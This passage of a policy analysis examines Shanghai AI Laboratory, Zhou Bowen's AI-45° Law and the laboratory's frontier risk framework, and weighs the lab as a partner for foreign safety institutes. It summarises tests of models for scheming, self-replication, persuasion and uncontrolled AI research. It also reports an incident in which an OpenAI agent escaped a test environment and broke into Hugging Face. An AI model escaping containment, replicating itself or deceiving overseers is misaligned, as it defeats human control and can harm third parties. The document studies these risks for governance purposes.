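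Hosting the forum is the closest the laboratory comes to an organising role in this record, and nothing in it suggests that the laboratory helps to run WAIC as a whole. Hosting shows that the conference's organisers trusted the laboratory with an important session and wanted visitors to see it, but they would have had the same reasons to choose a successful company or university. The launches are even weaker evidence, because any exhibitor would like to announce a product while the press is there.

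Xi Jinping opened the 2026 WAIC. He put forward four points on global AI governance in his keynote speech, according to Yicai's *陈吉宁会见图灵奖得主、Openmind研究院首席科学家理查德·萨顿* (2026). His presence gave the conference a national standing that a mayor's speech could not, and some of that prestige passed to the institutes featured there. But he does not discuss who runs the laboratory in any known account of the speech.

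The events around the speech are better evidence about control, because they show how instructions from Beijing reach Shanghai. Fudan University's *Governance Events* (2026) reports that Xi, on a visit in April 2025, urged the city to take the lead in "every aspect of AI development and governance". Shanghai's Party committee adopted a new policy document on AI on 24 July 2026, a week after the forum at the laboratory. Shanghai Observer's *After the Plenum* (2026) introduces that decision with an account of Xi's keynote.

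A month later, on 25 August, the committee's leaders held a study session on Xi's statements about AI. Zhou, the speaker, gave his views on research, computing infrastructure, industry, governance and training, according to Yicai's *奋力把上海打造成为人工智能发展和治理创新高地！* (2026). Chen, who chaired the session, then called for stronger basic models, more AI for science and faster work on standards for testing AI. The laboratory works in all of these areas, but Chen was addressing the city's officials in general. The session shows Zhou explaining the central leadership's policy to the city's leaders, who were deciding how Shanghai should carry it out. He was there as an adviser, so the session does not prove that the committee can appoint or dismiss him.

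## Zhou Bowen's programme and the dispute over the laboratory's role in AI safety

Zhou wants Shanghai AI Laboratory to build more capable AI and to make AI safer. His best-known idea, the AI-45° Law, concerns how fast capability and safety should advance relative to each other. Some foreign analysts see the laboratory as a natural partner for AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI systems and study their risks. The main reason to doubt this is that the laboratory builds such systems itself.

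### The AI-45° Law

Zhou presented the idea in his speech to the WAIC plenary session on 4 July 2024. Xinmin Evening News reported that he showed a graph with AI capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis. He said capability was growing exponentially, while safety work was scattered and usually came late. His examples of safety work included guardrails and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Zhou called the result "lame" (跛脚) development and blamed a large gap in investment, with far fewer skilled people and much less computing power going to safety than to capability.

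Zhou's "law" is a recommendation that AI should, over the long term, roughly follow a 45-degree line on which safety and capability rise together. AI can stray from the line for a while, but it should not stay long below it, where capability has outrun safety. It should not stay long above it either, where safety is ahead, because that would hold back progress and industrial use.

In December 2024 Zhou and three colleagues at the laboratory turned the speech into a position paper, *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), which added two boundaries on the dangerous side of the graph. The red lines, at the lower right where capability is high and safety is low, mark irreversible catastrophic outcomes. The paper takes five examples from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between mainly Chinese and Western experts: autonomous replication or improvement,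 power-seeking, help with weapons, cyberattacks and deception. The yellow line comes earlier, as a warning. Models need only basic testing before they reach it and stricter safeguards once they pass it.

The paper also proposes a three-stage technical route to safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle most intellectual tasks. The stages follow the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation". In the first, approximate alignment, developers train a model on good examples until it broadly follows human values. In the second, people can inspect the model's reasoning and correct it, for instance by giving feedback or changing its internal workings. In the third, the model reflects on its own decisions and considers what would have happened if it had chosen differently. Zhou said in July 2024 that most research was still at the first stage, with some attempts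 at the second. By December, he and his co-authors had placed OpenAI's new o1 model in a basic form of the third.

The weak point is measurement, because a 45-degree angle is meaningful only if both axes have units, and neither the speech nor the paper gives any. Without units, rescaling one axis could move a model from below the line to above it. Yang and colleagues left empirical validation to future work.

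Zhou went a little further at WAIC in July 2025, when he proposed a scale from L1 to L5 for general AI, with safety standards attached. An L4 system can outdo 99% of human experts in many fields and should be able to reflect on itself as it evolves, according to *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from Concordia AI, which follows AI safety in China. The scale links a safety requirement to a level of capability but still doesn't measure safety. At the same conference, Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre at the central planning agency, praised the law as a leading Chinese example of thinking about frontier safety.

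### From a line on a graph to risk zones

The laboratory's risk framework is a more practical version of the same idea. The laboratory wrote it with Concordia AI and published it in July 2025 as a guideline for developers of general-purpose models. The laboratory's accompanying technical report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), applied the method to 18 models.

For each risk, the evaluators consider where people will use a model, who or what might cause harm, and which of the model's abilities would make the harm possible. They then define a red line, which is an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line, which is a concrete scenario that could lead to it. A model in the green zone is fit for routine use with continuous monitoring. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model is in the red zone, developers should suspend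 its development, deployment or both. Because each risk has its own thresholds, nobody has to calculate an overall safety score, which partly solves the problem of units.

| Risk domain | Zones in the 2025 report | New tests in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | All models green | Yes |
| Biological and chemical risks | Yellow not ruled out for most models | No |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models yellow | Yes |
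| Strategic deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | Yes |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | All models green | Yes |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | Yes |
| Collusion between AI agents | No zone given | No |

No model was in the red zone in 2025, although newer models tended to have lower safety scores in cyber offence, persuasion and collusion. AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, the project's website, lists accidents among its four main categories of risk, but none of the seven domains belongs to that category.

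The newest version of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, version 1.5 (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 15 February 2026), reports tests of 13 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its overview of the risks no longer includes zones, so a reader cannot easily tell whether a model has moved from green to yellow since 2025.

One risk tested this way is persuasion, in which a model changes the opinions of people or other models through dialogue, especially by unfair means. In one kind of test, a model discusses a controversial topic over several turns and tries to shift the other side's view. In another, it tries to influence AI agents in a simulated decision, such as a vote. AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)*, the laboratory's own summary, reports success rates of 82.2% to 98.8% for shifting opinions and 65% to 94% for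 votes. Attempts rarely backfired, and some smaller models did better than larger ones.

These high rates count any shift in the intended direction, however small, so a rate of 98.8% doesn't mean that a model won over almost everyone. The summary also doesn't state whether the targets in the 82.2–98.8% range were people or AI models. For the new tests, the abstract of the full report mentions only persuasion between models. If the figures measure that, they are weak evidence about people.

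The researchers also tried to make models more resistant to persuasion. They collected 9,566 records of human behaviour, added reasoning that showed how a person might resist persuasion, and trained models on the result. They then rewarded the models for arguing logically and keeping to their position. The training reduced the models' shifts of opinion by up to 62.36% without harming their general abilities. It makes AI agents harder to manipulate, which is useful when agents deal with one another, but it does not reduce a model's ability to persuade people.

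The laboratory chose its models by the end of January 2026, so its results do not cover models released since. In September Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, told Yicai that AI had probably crossed some of the five red lines he had helped to draft. He was thinking of a July incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

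### The drive for more capable AI

On the same day he presented the AI-45° Law, Zhou gave a second talk at WAIC, on how to reach AGI. According to Zheng, he argued that earlier systems had been either specialised or general. AlphaGo could beat the best human Go players but do nothing else, while large language models could do many things but were slow to gain expert skill. Zhou wanted to combine the two approaches (通专融合). He aimed for a model that outperforms 90% of professionals and can still handle a wide range of tasks. His plan had three layers: strong general models, methods for adding specialist skill, and systems that gather their own data and improve by interacting with the world.

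The third layer is in tension with the red lines, since autonomous improvement is one of the five. Zhou returned to the subject in a speech at a Shanghai innovation forum in September 2026, published as *周伯文：“AGI4S六问”之再思考，人工智能与科学发现，双轮驱动新范式变革* (Zhou, 2026). He called for AI that keeps improving itself as it proposes hypotheses, tests them and learns from the results. This is compatible with the red lines only if people keep control of the process. The laboratory's tests for uncontrolled AI research are therefore especially relevant to its own systems.

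Science is now the main use Zhou has in mind for AI. He told Huang in July 2026 that research would be "the next coding". He said the share of AI-written code that was usable had risen from under 5% to over 88% in about 18 months, whereas AI completed only about 3% of real research tasks from start to finish. Programmers can check code immediately, but experiments take time and money, and most failures are never published. By September he was also citing a success in which 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to produce a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move.

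Intern Duanyan, the research platform the laboratory launched in July 2026, is meant to give AI this missing feedback. It records what researchers try and what goes wrong, so that models can learn from failures as well as published successes. Zhou's main example was a project with Wuhan University on making chemicals with electricity, a field with almost two million possible combinations of process settings. The platform helped choose promising settings, and an automated laboratory tested them. Zhou said this had cut development time from between five and ten years to one or two. The platform was two months old at the time, so the figure must include either work on the 2025 version or a forecast.

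The academic committees that Zhou says now divide the laboratory's resources are part of the same drive. He told Fan and Jiang about a doctoral student whose idea won support. The student became a trainee researcher and now leads a larger team than some senior scientists. Applicants do not have to write a long proposal, and Zhou counts showing that an approach does not work as a success. He did not mention any requirement that the committees reserve money or computing power for safety. If there is no such requirement, safety researchers have to compete with everyone else for resources.

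### Mountain climbing and China's role

In the same interview, Zhou rejected the idea that development and safety are in a tug-of-war. He compared them to climbing a mountain, where each step up has to land on safe ground. He said a climber should not ignore danger to reach the top, but should not stop climbing for safety either. He also compared AI to a tiger cub that looks sweet when small but may turn on people when grown.

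The comparison restates the AI-45° Law in plainer language and gives the same warning against too much caution. Zhou was stricter when he closed the main WAIC forum on 17 July 2026. According to Jiemian, he said that AI can act for people but cannot take responsibility for them, and that people should never hand over decisions faster than they can verify AI. The AI-45° Law lets capability get ahead of safety for a while. This rule has no such allowance, but it applies to how people use AI, not to how fast laboratories develop it.

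Zhou also praises China's part in AI governance. He told Fan and Jiang that China was strong across the whole field, from talent and computing power to applications, and that its leaders had long kept to one policy of coordinating development and security. He contrasted this with the swings between America's two parties and the disagreements within Europe. He also told Huang that people often feel international talks make no real progress without China.

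It is hard to know how much weight such remarks deserve. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* points out that shrewd public figures in China generally avoid voicing beliefs that conflict with Party guidelines. Zhou's praise is to be expected from the head of a state laboratory, whatever he thinks privately. His warnings about risk are somewhat better evidence of his views, because his 2024 complaint that safety was short of resources went further than the official line required. But the Party also officially favours balancing development and safety, so the AI-45° Law was unlikely to get him into trouble.

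### A partner for foreign safety institutes?

China was absent when the safety institutes of nine countries and the EU first met as a network in November 2024. MERICS argued that working with the laboratory would be in Europe's interest because the European AI Office lacks the technical depth of institutions like it.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, came to a similar view after a systematic review of public sources. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* names the laboratory as one of the five most promising Chinese counterparts and recommends it for technical research, evaluations and international cooperation. The reasons include the laboratory's widely used platform for testing models, OpenCompass, and SALAD-Bench, which tests safety on subjects from toxic content to biological weapons. The full paper, *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, describes Peng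 Cheng Laboratory, another state-backed institute, as less suitable because of its close links to the Chinese military. But IAPS notes that Shanghai AI Laboratory mainly aims to support Chinese industry and achieve technical breakthroughs, and that safety "is not its stated focus".

The opposing argument is that a state laboratory pursuing general AI cannot act as an independent check on it. No named critic is known to have made this argument about Shanghai AI Laboratory. Johnson (2025) makes a similar argument in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, a paper for the Jamestown Foundation, a research organisation in Washington. He argues that the Party treats AGI as a top national project, and that success would bind advanced AI to Party-state governance. Johnson never mentions the laboratory, and the institute he discusses most is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial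 Intelligence. His argument may well apply in Shanghai too, but it is not evidence of how the laboratory runs its tests.

China has also chosen a different body as its official counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025, is a network of existing institutions, and DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* lists the laboratory as a member. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that the association mainly represents China abroad and does not test models itself. Several of its members, including the laboratory, do test models. A foreign institute would therefore go to CnAISDA for formal relations and to the laboratory, among others, for technical work.

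#### The quality of its evaluations

The published tests are the best argument for the laboratory. They cover leading Chinese and foreign models, and those in the 2025 report used Inspect, the free testing software from Britain's safety institute. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the laboratory's framework and results as building on the best international practice.

Singer and colleagues are more cautious, writing that the quality of evaluations by CnAISDA's members "is sometimes unclear". The laboratory's summary of its 2026 report contains an example. According to the text, every model failed to get past professional cyber defences, but the table beside it gives three models a score of 0.333 for attacks on defended systems. This may be only a slip in the summary, and an outside team could check by repeating the tests.

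More seriously, neither risk report tests any of the laboratory's own Intern models. The laboratory has judged its competitors' systems against its red and yellow lines without publishing the same results for its own. It could easily correct this in the next version.

#### International work

In its review, IAPS found few examples of international work by the laboratory, but there are more now. Scientists from the laboratory signed the "Shanghai Consensus" at an IDAIS meeting in July 2025, along with the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The signatories called for red lines that other countries could verify. However, signing a statement is much easier than sharing test methods or results, and the laboratory is not known to have tested a model jointly with a foreign safety institute.

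Zhou's page at Tsinghua University makes the larger claim that international AI safety institutions have adopted the risk framework, but it does not name any. A statement from one such institution would confirm the claim, and a published joint test would be stronger evidence.

#### Independence from government

The British and American institutes are also government bodies, so state backing alone does not disqualify the laboratory. Unlike the laboratory, those institutes do not build leading models of their own. They also test systems with the cooperation of the companies that make them, while the laboratory chose models for its risk reports from those already available. There is no sign that Chinese companies must show it a model before release or follow its advice.

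The laboratory does not appear to have bound itself either. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve AI developers with published policies on severe risks, and Shanghai AI Laboratory is not one of them. METR may have left it out because the framework is a guideline for developers in general rather than a promise about the laboratory's own models.

If the laboratory published a finding that a model from a major Chinese company, or one of its own, was in the red zone, and the model's release was then delayed, that would be strong evidence of the laboratory's independence. It has not reported any model in the red zone, so its record so far cannot provide this evidence.

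#### The share of effort spent on safety

The laboratory has a Center for Safe & Trustworthy AI, and Zhou, the laboratory's director, is a named author on the centre's papers. There is little other evidence of how much the laboratory invests in safety. Four of the 15 selected works on Zhou's Tsinghua page are listed under safety and trustworthiness, but one predates his time as director, and a list of papers is a poor guide to money or staff. The latest risk report has 21 authors, a sizeable team for one project, though it is unclear how many of them work on safety full-time.

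Foreign institutes that want a partner more clearly devoted to safety have at least one other candidate, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Researchers there published their own tests for frontier risks in *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Some of them also work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, so choosing the institute would not mean working with a partner outside the state system.

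Zhou suggested the right measure in 2024, when he compared the people and computing power that the field as a whole devotes to safety with what it devotes to capability. The laboratory could publish the same comparison for itself, but it is not known to have done so.
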